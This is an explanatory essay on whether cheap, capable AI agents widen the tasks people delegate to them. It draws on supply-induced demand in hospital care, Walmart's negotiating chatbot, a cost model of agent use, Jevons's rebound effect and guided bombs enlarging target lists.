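# How cheap and capable AI agents widen the set of tasks handed to them

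## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Walmart buys from more than 100,000 suppliers. Around a fifth have signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more buyers to bargain with them would have cost more than it brought in, as Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues explain in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*. Walmart now uses a chatbot to bargain with them.

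The general claim is that a machine's availability changes what people delegate to it. When an AI agent becomes cheap, capable and easy to reach, organisations may use it beyond their existing work. They may take up cases once too small to bother with, use the agent for decisions nobody designed it to make, and drop human checks that had limited how much they could do. If so, a forecast that counts only how many of today's jobs a machine could take over will underestimate how much work people delegate.

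The claim is causal, and it can be false. Many agents are available but hardly anyone uses them, so availability is at most one of several conditions for their use. Olson (2026), in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, reports that of the 320 million trips Uber and its food-delivery arm processed in the week of Halloween 2026, 500 food deliveries and four rides came through an agent.

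There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a workable definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Economists tend to include the person the agent acts for. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that perceive, reason and act on behalf of human principals. Acting on someone's behalf makes the arrangement a delegation, which here means handing a task or decision to another person or to a machine, with or without a later check. People also delegate to machines too simple to meet Anthropic's definition, such as a formula that prints a score, and much of the longer-run evidence concerns those.

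### Hospital beds and the people who fill them

Health economists have argued over a claim of this form for more than sixty years. Around 1960, the American health-services researcher Milton Roemer found that places with more general hospital beds per head also used more hospital days per head. He also had a natural experiment in a single hospital that added many beds. *Do More Hospital Beds Lead to Higher Hospitalization Rates?* (Delamater, Messina and colleagues, 2013) summarizes Roemer's law as "hospital beds that are built tend to be used". The law is usually stated only for insured populations, where patients do not pay the full price themselves.

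The law is the best-known example of supply-induced demand, which is when people use a service more because it is available, beyond what they would have sought on their own. The difficult part of this definition is the comparison with what people would have sought anyway.

Supplier-induced demand is a narrower idea with a confusingly similar name, in which the seller induces the demand. Evans (1974), in *Supplier-Induced Demand*, argued that doctors know so much more than patients that they can influence how much care patients ask for. Using Canadian and American figures, he put the response of output to the number of doctors at around 80 per cent. Johnson (2014), in *Physician-Induced Demand*, uses a stricter definition from the economist Thomas McGuire. It requires the doctor to influence demand against the doctor's own view of the patient's best interests, so talking a reluctant patient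 into an operation she needs does not count.

A demand curve gives the quantity people want at each price. The Incidental Economist's *Supplier-induced demand vs. supply-sensitive care*, a health-policy blog post, contrasts two ways extra supply might lead to more care. In the ordinary theory, the curve stays where it is, and people move along it to a larger quantity as care becomes cheaper. Under supplier-induced demand, the curve itself shifts, so patients want more at every price. A third possibility is that demand exceeded supply from the start, and each new bed serves someone who was already going without. All three produce the same observation, more beds and more patients, which is why the dispute has lasted so long.

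The early tests did not separate them well. In 1978 Victor Fuchs compared American areas with many and few surgeons. Since surgeons may settle where the patients are, he predicted their numbers from factors, such as hotel receipts, that attract surgeons but should not create a need for surgery. He found that 10% more surgeons went with 3% more surgery. *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths* (Dranove, 1994) applied the same kind of analysis to births, where doctors can create almost no demand, and it still appeared to show that obstetricians increase the number of births. One fault in the method was that it dealt badly with patients who travel to a doctor in another area.

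Later studies are harder to dismiss. Johnson reviews one in which Medicare, the American public insurer for the elderly, cut thoracic surgeons' fees in 1990. The surgeons operated more and recovered on average 70% of their lost income. In another, researchers sent fake patients to Chinese doctors who profited from prescribing. Patients who showed no knowledge of when a drug was appropriate got prescriptions 25% more often than those who did, though a doctor might have taken the informed remark as a request for no drugs. *Physicians Treating Physicians*, by Johnson and Rehavi, found that doctors giving birth in California were almost 10% less likely to have a caesarean than comparable women. The two groups' choice of hospitals and obstetricians explained only a quarter of the gap. So some inducement by doctors is real, at least where the doctor gains by it.

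Estimates of how bed supply affects hospital use vary widely. Ginsburg and Koretz (1983), in *Bed availability and hospital utilization*, noted earlier results ranging from no effect to a one-to-one relationship, and estimated that 10% more beds would raise use by Medicare patients by about 4%. Delamater and colleagues examined over a million admissions in Michigan and found more hospital use in areas with more available beds, even after adjusting for local rates of heart attack, stroke and hip fracture, conditions for which doctors seldom disagree about admission. But Michigan licenses beds according to predicted need, so some areas may have more beds partly because their patients need more care. Results also differ between countries. *Preventable hospitalizations through ED* lists English and Swedish research that linked more beds to more admissions from emergency departments, and American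 research that linked them to fewer.

The largest test came from the Hill-Burton programme, under which the US government subsidised hospital building from 1947 to 1971. Chung, Gaynor and Richards-Shubik (2016), in *Subsidies and Structure*, found that admissions in subsidised counties eventually rose by 18%, and that patients occupied the added beds about 71% of the time, close to the national rate. They conclude that there had been unmet demand. They may be right, since many of these counties were poor and rural, and some had had no hospital. But Roemer would have predicted the same occupancy, so we can't tell from occupancy alone which explanation is correct.

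Walmart's chatbot looks more like a case of unmet demand than induced demand. The company presumably already wanted better terms from its small suppliers, and a cheap negotiator moved it along an existing demand curve. That is enough to support the claim that availability changes what people delegate, but supply-induced demand requires someone to start wanting a thing done because a machine is available to do it. This can happen without a salesman. The health researcher John Wennberg suggested that doctors respond to a half-conscious knowledge of how many beds are free, and a manager with an idle agent is in much the same position.

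Neither reading settles whether the extra use is good. Patients can want more care because of their doctors and be better off for it, and an organisation can work through a real backlog of cases that it would have been better off leaving alone.

### Three kinds of expansion

Delegation can grow in three ways, and Walmart's use of negotiating software includes all of them.

One kind of growth is more cases of the same decision. *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (Talking Logistics, 2023) reports that Walmart invited 100 small suppliers to its pilot and the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. Inviting the next thousand would be this kind of growth. It can be measured by counting cases, provided that "case" means the same thing throughout and somebody counted before the tool arrived. The count also has to separate two sources of growth. Tasks that nobody did before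 belong to the new-task margin (economists' "extensive margin"), while growth or savings on tasks people already did belong to the existing-task margin (the "intensive margin"). Jacob Gorm Larsen, then head of digital procurement at the shipping company Maersk, was describing the new-task margin when he told Fortune (2021) that such software would suit one-off contracts too small ever to justify a human negotiating team.

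The set of tasks can also widen when the same tool is given a new kind of decision. After the pilot, Walmart extended the chatbot to transport rates, some goods for resale and mid-tier suppliers. This drift from a system's original purpose is usually called function creep. Counting decisions does little to detect it, because the total may not change. The useful evidence is a record of what the tool was for, what its makers tested it on, and whether anyone tested it again before the new use. Retesting matters because good results with small suppliers are weak evidence of how the chatbot will perform with haulage firms.

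Another change is the removal of a human step. MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* describes Walmart's AI settling replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval, whereas at Maersk a human expert still approves the final agreement. The time and money a person spends checking a machine's work is the verification cost, and once the machine's own part is cheap, this may be most of what is left to save. Removing the human step could leave the number of completed negotiations unchanged, so the evidence has to come from inside the process and show who signed, how long they took over each case, and how often they overruled the machine. A rule that requires approval is weak evidence by itself that a person is checking the work, because an official who approves several hundred cases an hour is not really checking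 them.

An organisation can do all three at once, and doing one often frees capacity for another. But a study showing that an organisation does one does not show that it does the others.

### What else could explain the growth

Saying that availability caused an expansion means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the tool. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so it has to be estimated from a comparison group, an experiment or a model. The estimated effect can be much smaller than the total change over the period. In the model that Chung and colleagues fitted, the number of hospital beds in the United States rose from 427,711 in 1948 to 858,532 in 1975. With the Hill-Burton subsidies set to zero, the same model gives 785,643 beds in 1975. The subsidies therefore account for nearly 73,000 beds, or 17% of the growth, whereas a before-and-after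 comparison would have attributed all of the growth to them.

Demand may have risen for reasons unrelated to the tool. An insurer whose claims double will process more claims with or without a new tool, and may buy the tool because the claims doubled. If similar organisations without the tool grew just as fast, the claim being tested fails for that case. The best test uses a tool introduced for reasons unrelated to the workload. Chung and colleagues came close to this by using the priority lists that states drew up at the start of the programme, which took no account of how well organised a county's hospital promoters were. Their estimate of the effect on beds rose as a result.

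A weaker method is to measure everything that might drive demand and attribute the rest of the change to supply. *Demand-side determinants of rising hospital admissions in Germany* uses this method and finds that ageing, illness and similar factors leave most of the change in admissions unexplained. It attributes the rest to the supply side only "presumably", and that caution is right because the unexplained part also includes the effects of any cause that nobody measured.

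The test can also be run in reverse, by raising demand and seeing whether use rises too. PNHP, an American doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, summarises a study of the years before and after Medicare began, when millions of people gained cover. Hospital admissions averaged 12.8 per 100 people before and 12.7 after. They rose among the old and the poor and fell slightly among everyone else, as one would expect if capacity set the total.

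The work may also have only changed hands. An agent's log is a poor place to check for this, because every task in it looks like growth. A better test counts all the work, whoever does it. Dror Lavy, Barnea and colleagues (2023) did this in *Unique patterns of healthcare utilization*, after the Israeli city of Ashdod got a new hospital. Among members of one health insurer, yearly emergency visits inside the city rose from 0.13 to 0.54 per person, while visits elsewhere fell from 0.40 to 0.16, so more than half of the local increase had moved from other places. Some of the increase was new, since total emergency visits rose by 33% relative to a comparison region. Hospital admissions did not measurably change, which fits poorly with Roemer's law. Displacement was greater under the Hill-Burton programme, where reductions elsewhere offset up to 72% of the beds it directly added.

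Another difficulty is that people who adopt an agent early may be those with the most ambitious plans, who might have done more even without it. Randomly assigning access would deal with this. Otherwise, researchers can follow the same people before and after they get the tool, or hold the task constant. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions that began with nearly identical queries in two Perplexity products, a search tool and an agent called Computer. The agent worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search. Because the opening queries matched so closely, bigger questions cannot explain a gap that large. However, this is a measure of machine work per session, and it doesn't show whether people delegated tasks that would otherwise have gone undone.

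Improvement in the tool is the hardest rival explanation to separate from the effect of price. If an agent can do something it could not do last year, people may hand over more because it works, regardless of price. The timing of changes in use can help distinguish the two explanations. Anthropic found that the very longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, its programming agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across the release of new models, whereas better capability alone should have produced jumps. Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious projects played a part, but the product around the model was also improving daily, and the figure fell somewhat after mid-January.

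That argument is about capability, so the effect of price is still an open question. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price of the cheapest class of language models halves about every 1.1 years and that of the middle class every 1.55 years. The price of flagship models shows no steady fall, because models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that do not. If organisations kept using an unchanged cheap model while its price dropped, and then gave it more to do, that would be good evidence that price matters. A jump in use when a better model comes out at the old price would suggest that capability matters. The two effects are not wholly separate, though, because a better model may also need less checking, which makes it cheaper to use at the same list price.

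## Why lower costs bring in new tasks

When a tool gets cheaper, people save money on work they already do, and some other work becomes worth doing for the first time. Yang and colleagues, a team from Harvard and the AI company Perplexity, give a simple model that separates these two effects.

In the model, a task consists of s steps, where a step is a small unit of work such as looking something up or running a piece of code. A person can do the task with a chat tool, which answers one question at a time, or hand the whole thing to an agent. Either way, the cost is

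cost = f + m·s

where f is a fixed cost per task and m is the cost of each step. With chat, f is small because it covers only the typing of a question, but m is large because the person plans every step, reads every answer and then acts on it. With an agent, f is larger because the person has to spell out the whole job and review the result, while m is smaller because the machine carries out the steps itself. Setting the two costs equal gives the length of task at which they break even:

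s* = (f_agent − f_chat) / (m_chat − m_agent)

Chat is cheaper for tasks shorter than a threshold length s*, and the agent is cheaper for longer ones. The user has a limited budget and picks the set of tasks with the greatest total value that fits within it. An unfinished task is worth nothing, and a longer task is worth at least as much as a shorter one.

When an agent becomes available, the user's surplus changes. Surplus is the value of the completed tasks minus their cost. The change equals the savings on tasks the user keeps doing (the existing-task margin), plus the surplus from tasks the user adds (the new-task margin), minus the surplus from tasks the user drops. A user may drop a small task to pay for a large one that has become affordable.

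Yang and colleagues illustrate this with four tasks and a budget of 87, using numbers chosen to make the point. With chat alone, the user does the two middle tasks and has a surplus of 33. With the agent available, the user does all four and the surplus is 253. Of the gain of 220, savings account for 46 and new tasks for 174. Chat still does the shortest task at the same price as before, but the user can now afford it because the agent saved money on the other tasks. So an agent can lead to more work that it doesn't do itself, which may be why people who took up Perplexity's agent also began to use the company's search tool more.

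### What the model does not predict

The model's first proposition is that the set of affordable tasks "weakly expands", meaning it grows or stays the same. This is nearly true by construction. Users still have chat and choose whichever option is cheaper, so adding an agent can't make any task more expensive, and every task that was affordable stays affordable. The proposition holds even if the agent is too expensive to use.

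The proposition therefore does not predict how many tasks will enter. That depends on how many were just out of reach at the old cost, which Yang and colleagues did not know. They also could not observe how much users valued the tasks, so they could not test their results about value and surplus. The proposition also depends on the old option staying available. If a company closes its telephone line when it launches a chatbot, some tasks may become harder for its customers.

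The proposition also doesn't show that the new tasks are worth their cost. "Affordable" means only that the cost fits within the budget. The user in the model maximises total value, not value minus cost, so a user with money to spare will pay $10 for a task worth $5. This is why Yang and colleagues can prove that surplus does not fall, but only for users who were already spending their whole budget.

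### A worked example

Some invented tasks show how the model behaves with realistic prices. Yang and colleagues put the cost per step at $2.05 for a person using Perplexity's search tool and $0.16 for a person using its agent. The $2.05 is mostly human labour and depends on assumed times, such as five minutes to run a command and fifteen to write a file.

They have no such estimate for the fixed costs. As a proxy, they used the length of what people typed, which was about 46% greater with the agent, but this leaves out the reviewing. So suppose the fixed cost is $1 for chat and $8 for the agent. The $8 is at least plausible, because elsewhere they allow ten minutes of human oversight per task, which would cost between $4 and $11 at the wages they use.

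With these numbers, s* is 7 divided by 1.89, or about 3.7, so the agent is cheaper for any task of four steps or more. Suppose also that people do a task whenever it is worth more to them than it costs, which is a simpler rule than the one in the model.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and is worth $30. Doing it by chat costs $1 plus $2.05 per step, or $42, so nobody does it. Doing it with an agent costs $8 plus $0.16 per step, or $11.20, so the task becomes worth doing and the user gains $18.80. Maersk's small one-off contracts would be tasks of this sort.

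A task of 100 steps might be worth only $20. (This example drops the assumption that longer tasks are worth more, which is convenient for the proofs. Plenty of long jobs are worth little, like searching an old archive for one misfiled letter.) Using the agent would cost $24, so the user doesn't hand the task over. The user could hand it over if the price per step fell by five cents or if they dropped $5 worth of review, since either change would bring the cost down to $19.

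But even if steps were free, the agent would still cost $8 per task in instruction and review, so handing it a task worth less than that would lose money. Reducing checks would then be the main way left to bring in smaller tasks, which is why removing a human step can lead people to hand over more tasks.

Dropping the review is a mistake if the errors it would have caught cost more, on average, than the review itself. Suppose a $5 review would have caught a $60 error one time in ten. The review was then worth $6, and without it a task that seems to gain the user $1 loses $5 on average. The user may not notice for a long time, because the review was how they found errors.

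The model also assumes that review costs the same however many steps a task has, which understates the cost of long tasks. If review added 50 cents per step, the 20-step task would cost $21.20 and still be handed to agents, but the 100-step task would cost $74.

### Harm to people outside the transaction

So far the example has counted only the user's gains and losses. Suppose the 20-step task also has a 10 per cent chance of doing $250 of harm to somebody else, an expected harm of $25. The user still gains $18.80 and goes ahead, but society loses $6.20. Before the agent was available, the task cost $42 and nobody did it, so the high price of human labour happened to protect the other person.

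Economists call such a harm an externality, and it is the clearest reason to expect too much delegation, not merely more of it. It also affects how much people check. If skipping $5 of review raised the chance of harm from 10 to 20 per cent, outsiders would lose another $25 on average. A user who cares only about saving the $5 would still skip the review.

The effect can also go the other way. People do too few of the tasks that benefit outsiders, so a cheaper agent could bring the number closer to the right level. The arithmetic doesn't show which kind of task is more common among those that lower costs would bring in.

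Shahidi and colleagues give a real example of the harmful sort. When AI makes it cheap to write a tailored cover letter, applicants may flood employers with applications. Employers then pay more to screen them and find it harder to pick the right person. One remedy is to charge people for the harm they impose on others, an idea that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. A charge of $25 would raise the cost of the 20-step task to $36.20, so it would not be handed to an agent. Shahidi and colleagues see the same logic in Cloudflare's "pay-per-crawl" feature, which lets website owners charge agents for visiting their pages. Website visits are easy to count and bill, but it would be much harder to set a charge for a wrongly refused insurance claim, especially if the person refused never learns of the error.

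### Jevons and the rebound effect

The argument that efficiency brings in new uses is much older than computers. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would lead Britain to burn more of it. People in Britain worried at the time that the country would run short of coal, and Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to hope, as many did, that better engines and furnaces would make it last longer.

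Jevons starts from the fact that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron then falls, and people buy more of it. Eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improved ones save. Jevons reported that in Scotland the coal needed for a ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount while total consumption rose tenfold, so the output of iron must have grown more than thirtyfold. This is a before-and-after comparison, though, and demand for iron would have risen a good deal anyway because the country was building railways.

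Jevons also described how cheaper steam power brought in new tasks. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to use, so "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Later engines were cheap enough to run, and people found work for them. Jevons expected further improvements to bring in steam ploughs and steam pumps that would move city sewage to the countryside, both of which were then almost commercially viable.

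Economists now call this the rebound effect. *Reconsidering the Rebound Effect*, by Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, gives the example of someone who buys a more fuel-efficient car and then drives more. The rebound is the share of the expected saving that the extra use cancels. Suppose a new engine should cut a firm's fuel use from 100 tons to 50. If the firm runs the engine more and burns 60 tons, it loses 10 of the 50 tons it expected to save, a rebound of 20 per cent. If it burns 110 tons, the rebound is 120 per cent. Economists call a rebound above 100 per cent "backfire", which is what Jevons predicted for coal.

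Whether total use rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity people want rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If fuel is the only cost, total fuel use rises when the elasticity is above one, because halving the price then more than doubles the quantity. If fuel is only part of the cost, demand has to be more responsive. When fuel makes up a quarter of the price, for example, the elasticity must be above four, because saving 1 per cent of the fuel lowers the price by only a quarter of 1 per cent.

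This matters for agents because the machine's work often accounts for less than half of a task's cost. In the 20-step task, the steps cost $3.20 out of $11.20. Even if the full $3.20 pays for computing, the elasticity would have to be above 3.5 for more efficient computing to increase the total amount of computing used.

Evidence from energy is mostly against backfire, in which greater efficiency raises total energy use. John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated" (quoted in Clark and Foster, *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question*, 2001). A later review, *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2016), found little support for backfire, but added that economists still understand little about economy-wide rebound, particularly when efficiency leads to new inventions. The Breakthrough Institute's reply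 to that review, *E2e Scholars Acknowledge the Importance of Rebound*, cites estimates of economy-wide rebound well above 100 per cent in China, India, Malaysia and South Korea.

The disagreement may partly come from looking at different uses. Jevons made an exception for household fires, where he thought most of the coal saved would stay saved. A family that is already warm has little use for more heat, whereas industry in 1865 was still finding new uses for cheap iron. Demand for agents seems more like demand for iron, but that is a guess the theory can't confirm.

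The argument about delegation does not require backfire. Even a rebound of 20 per cent includes some use that would not otherwise have happened, and people could hand many new tasks to agents while total spending on agents fell.

Several writers have applied Jevons's argument to AI. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, argues that cheaper programming makes it worthwhile to write software for temporary or individual needs. She leaves open whether total demand for software will grow by more than its cost falls. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, makes a similar argument about machine evaluation, the use of AI to score, rank or check things. A firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions might check them all. Hill offers this only as a hypothesis, and it would fail if firms had little unmet demand for checking, or if the cost of fitting the checks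 into their work outweighed the saving.

In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) go further and derive a form of backfire in which, under the conditions they set, total computing rises as its price falls. In their model, firms respond to cheaper AI by redesigning their agents to reason for longer, keep more in memory and use more tools, so each job takes more computing. A simulation supports the backfire result, but it contains the same mechanisms as the theory, so it is not independent evidence. More computing also need not mean more delegation, since an agent may use ten times as much computing on the same job.

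### Expansion without a price cut

All these arguments assume that people know what they want done and are waiting for it to become cheap enough, but organisations are often less orderly than that. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) described "organised anarchies", where goals are unclear or inconsistent, members do not fully understand how the organisation works, and the people involved in decisions keep changing. They mainly had universities in mind, but thought the description fits part of what almost any organisation does.

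In some organizations, a decision can begin without a problem. Problems, solutions, people and occasions for making a choice arrive more or less independently, and what gets decided depends on which of them come together. "A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" compares a meeting to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have to hand. It gives the computer as an example of a solution, calling it "an answer actively looking for a question".

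A company might buy an agent for its programmers. A few months later, at a meeting about recruitment, somebody in the personnel department who has seen the agent work suggests using it to rank applicants. Nobody had complained about how the company ranked them before. The agent's price has not changed, and the task had no value to anyone until the suggestion was made. This is closer to supply-induced demand in the strict sense than anything in the cost model, where every task has its value from the start. It also gives a different meaning to Olson's complaint that agents are a solution looking for a problem. He offered it as a reason why few people use them, but according to this theory, people will often find a problem for a solution if it stays available long enough.

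The theory is hard to test, and its best-known test does not cover this part of it. Cohen and colleagues built a computer simulation with ten choices, twenty problems and ten decision-makers. For simplicity, they used a single number for how effectively people's effort solved problems instead of representing particular solutions, so the simulation cannot show people finding problems for a solution they already have. Better evidence would be a dated record of what people were complaining about before the tool arrived. If the problem appears in meeting minutes only after the purchase, the garbage can theory is a reasonable explanation.

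Competition can also lead people to delegate even when they would prefer that nobody did. Suppose ten equally good candidates apply for a job that is worth $1,000 to each of them, so each has a 10 per cent chance. For $5, an agent will polish an application so that it is twice as likely to win as an unpolished one. If all ten pay, each still has a 10 per cent chance and is $5 worse off than if none had paid. But a candidate who refuses while the other nine pay has only a 1 in 19 chance. All ten therefore pay, because refusing would save each of them $5 but lose them about $47 in expected value.

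Shahidi and colleagues argue that using agents can be rational for each person and still leave the group worse off. The employer in this example may well respond by buying an agent to read the applications, so delegation on one side of the market creates demand for it on the other. Zhang and Zhang describe similar pressure among the companies that develop AI models, where a firm that stops improving loses value as its rivals improve. Their result does not show that the firms using the models face the same pressure.

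### Human review and slow steps

The main limit on this growth is the part of the work that people still have to do. Schieferdecker argues that as code gets cheaper to write, the scarce resources become checking, security and human judgement about what to build. More code also means more to review and maintain, so the total cost of software may not fall along with the cost of writing it. Checking costs money even when machines do it. In a study she cites of a team of AI agents that wrote software, repeated code review accounted for 59.4% of all the text the models processed.

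Cheap machine checking would only partly ease the shortage. Hill distinguishes between checking whether something meets a criterion, judging whether that criterion is the right one, and having the authority to commit the organisation. The cost of one can fall while the others stay expensive. Adding more machine checks also helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hill cites a test in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

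A chain of work can also go no faster than its slowest step. If an agent drafts 100 contracts a day but a lawyer can properly review only 20, the company can sign only 20, and a faster agent just lengthens the queue. In a related economic model, the O-ring model, one badly done step can ruin the whole product. It is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Yang and colleagues cite recent work that uses this model to argue that human bottlenecks limit the returns from automation. They also cite a study of programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which large gains in coding led to smaller gains in released software.

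These limits hold only while the organisation doesn't change the slow step. The company with 80 unread contracts a day could leave them in the queue or hire four more lawyers. It could also ask its current lawyer to review all 100, which would cut the time for each contract from 24 minutes to less than five in an eight-hour day.

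## Guided bombs and the growth of target lists

In the cost model, tasks stay undone because they cost the user too much. Similarly, an air force may leave a target alone because bombing it would kill too many civilians. Guided bombs lowered the number of civilian deaths planners could expect from a strike, which raises the question of whether planners then found more targets to bomb.

A guided bomb steers itself to a point that somebody else has chosen, and it can't call off the attack. It is not an AI agent, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when people hand over judgement, as they do with the newer software that finds targets. Guided bombs can still help show whether people attempt more once a tool makes each attempt safer and less harmful.

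### Laser and satellite guidance

Texas Instruments developed Paveway, the first widely used guided bomb, during the Vietnam War. It is a kit that fits onto an ordinary bomb. Someone in the attacking aircraft, or in a second one, points a laser at the target. A sensor in the bomb's nose picks up the reflected light, and the bomb corrects its course as it falls. Cloud, smoke and dust can block the beam.

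The usual measure of a bomb's accuracy is its circular error probable, the radius of the circle within which half the bombs fall. Murray (2007), in *The Moral and Ethical Implications of Precision-Guided Munitions*, puts this radius at 30 feet for the early laser-guided bombs in good weather, and says they cut the flights needed to destroy a target by 95 per cent. For the American B-17 bomber of the Second World War, the radius was about 3,300 feet. Schmitt (2005), in *Precision attack and international humanitarian law*, estimates that a B-17 force needed roughly 9,000 bombs to be fairly sure of destroying one small target.

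The Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, is a tail kit that steers a bomb using satellite positioning and sensors that track the bomb's motion. Schmitt puts its price in 2005 at about $20,000 and its error at about 20 feet when dropped from as far as 15 miles away. Laser-guided bombs can be more accurate, but the JDAM is cheap, and air forces can easily adapt most aircraft to carry it.

Guided bombs made up 8 or 9 per cent of the bombs dropped in the Gulf War of 1991, about a third in NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, and about two-thirds in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The campaign group Human Rights Watch counted 19,040 guided bombs among the 29,199 that American and British aircraft dropped in the 2003 invasion (*Off Target*, 2003). These figures don't show that target lists grew, because an air force that switched to guided bombs and kept hitting the same targets would produce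 the same percentages.

### How a barred target becomes a lawful one

The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives, and the rule of proportionality limits those attacks further. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Schmitt stresses that this is a comparison, so whether a given number of civilian deaths is excessive depends on the military advantage of hitting the target. The test is based on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, not on the strike's actual effects.

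Planners considering an attack on a command post in a residential street might expect unguided bombs to kill 30 civilians and judge that excessive. If a guided bomb with a smaller charge reduces the expected deaths to two, and the post's military value is unchanged, the same attack may become lawful.

Schmitt argues that precision has opened up many targets in this way, particularly in cities and at sites with both civilian and military uses. Attacks on such places usually harm some civilians, so he sees "a net increase in potential harm to the civilian population". Later in the article he writes that technology has "expanded the universe of strikeable targets" "while precluding a commensurate increase in ...". The two passages are consistent if "commensurate" means "in proportion", so that civilian deaths can rise, but by much less than the number of targets.

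Suppose, for example, that an air force has a list of 60 military targets. With unguided bombs, only 10 are permissible, and planners expect a strike on each to kill three civilians, or 30 in all. Guided bombs reduce the expected deaths to 0.8 per strike and make all 60 targets permissible. If the air force bombs them all, it can expect to kill 48 civilians, 60 per cent more than before, even though harm per strike has fallen by 73 per cent. It can expect to kill 22 fewer civilians at the original 10 targets but 40 at the 50 new ones, a rebound of 182 per cent. All 60 strikes can still be lawful, because the rule applies to each attack separately and does not limit the total harm.

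The result depends on the numbers chosen. With 37 permissible targets instead of 60, expected deaths would be just under 30, and guided bombs would have reduced civilian deaths overall. The example also leaves out what the extra strikes achieve. Schmitt points out that precise attacks on well-chosen parts of an enemy's system can reduce the number of targets an air force needs to hit, and may end the war sooner. If the 50 extra strikes shortened the war enough to save 19 civilians, fewer civilians would die overall.

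Schmitt makes a legal argument and doesn't count the targets that crossed the legal threshold. American planning for Iraq in 2003 shows part of the process. According to Human Rights Watch, planners used a computer model to find the weapon, fuze, angle and time of day that would achieve the strike's aim with the fewest civilian casualties. If the estimate was still above 30, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had to approve the strike. A senior official at Central Command, which ran the war, said the review had started with over 11,000 aim points. Planners threw out many and "mitigated" many others, and the coalition eventually hit 20 of the targets with high casualty estimates.

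The mitigated targets fit Schmitt's mechanism, since changing the weapon could mean that a strike no longer needed Rumsfeld's signature. But the official didn't say how many mitigated targets there were, and some of the changes, such as bombing at night when the streets were empty, didn't require a guided bomb.

### The strikes on Iraqi leaders

Human Rights Watch spent a month investigating in Iraq and found that bombing planned in advance had mostly done little harm to civilians. The main exception was 50 hurried air strikes on Iraqi leaders. None killed its intended target, and the four that the organisation studied closely killed 42 civilians.

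The intelligence used to aim the bombs was far less accurate than the bombs themselves. American forces located leaders partly by intercepting calls on Thuraya satellite phones, which contain a positioning chip. The manufacturer said that the chip was accurate to within 100 metres, so a caller could be anywhere in an area of 31,400 square metres, which in a crowded neighbourhood includes many homes. Even a bomb that landed within six metres of its aim point could therefore miss the caller by about 100 metres.

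It is also unclear how analysts knew who was holding a phone. Iraqi leaders probably assumed that the Americans were tracking these phones, and may have laid false trails. Tips from informants were no more reliable. On the first night of the war, American forces hit a farm outside central Baghdad with four 2,000-pound bombs and up to 40 cruise missiles after a tip that Saddam Hussein was there. He survived, and the strike caused 15 civilian casualties.

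Human checks on the strikes also failed. A Defense Department source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command had not properly estimated civilian harm for all of these strikes because it believed there was no time. Assessments after the strikes were too slow to show commanders that the method was failing, which helps explain how the number of strikes reached 50.

The wish to kill Saddam Hussein existed independently of the bombs, so the strikes partly met existing demand. But there is some evidence that the available technology also shaped the task. In August 2003, a few months after these strikes, a US Air Force report criticised how the service had attacked fleeting targets in Afghanistan and recommended studying how far technology was driving doctrine. Human Rights Watch thinks the criticism applies equally to Iraq, and partly blames a "fascination" with tracking people by phone. A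 Pentagon official told Voice of America that such strikes can shorten a war if they remove key leaders, which is true but did not happen here. By mid-November 2003, 40 of the 55 most wanted Iraqis were dead or in custody, all since the declared end of major combat.

### Whether precision makes wars easier to start

In *How This Precision Weapon Reengineered Modern War*, an interview about his history of Paveway, Stern (2026) argues that guided bombs also made it easier to go to war. During the Vietnam War, officials in Washington feared that bombing airfields and missile sites would kill Soviet or Chinese advisers and widen the conflict, so they restricted what pilots could attack. Guided bombs eased this political problem as well as a military one, because they could hit a single target from a safe distance.

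Stern thinks later presidents valued guided bombs because these let them act almost alone, without first moving battalions into position. *How Smart Bombs Enable Dumb Wars* (Bateman and Stern, 2026) discusses Ronald Reagan's 1986 raid on Libya, which a small circle planned without telling Congress or many of the White House staff.

Stern describes Paveway as "almost arguing for its own use". He means that a cheap, accurate and apparently humane option leads officials to consider interventions they would not otherwise take seriously. He thinks the United States has done "a lot more bombing" than it would have without the promise of precision, though he admits this is hard to prove.

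His own history supports more than one reading. Cold War governments already wanted low-risk ways to fight because they feared nuclear escalation, and Paveway met that demand. But Weldon Word, the engineer who led the programme, also tried to build things the military did not yet know it needed, which is closer to supply-induced demand. The United States had also bombed on a vast scale in the Second World War without guided bombs. Some later interventions might have gone ahead without them too, and killed more people.

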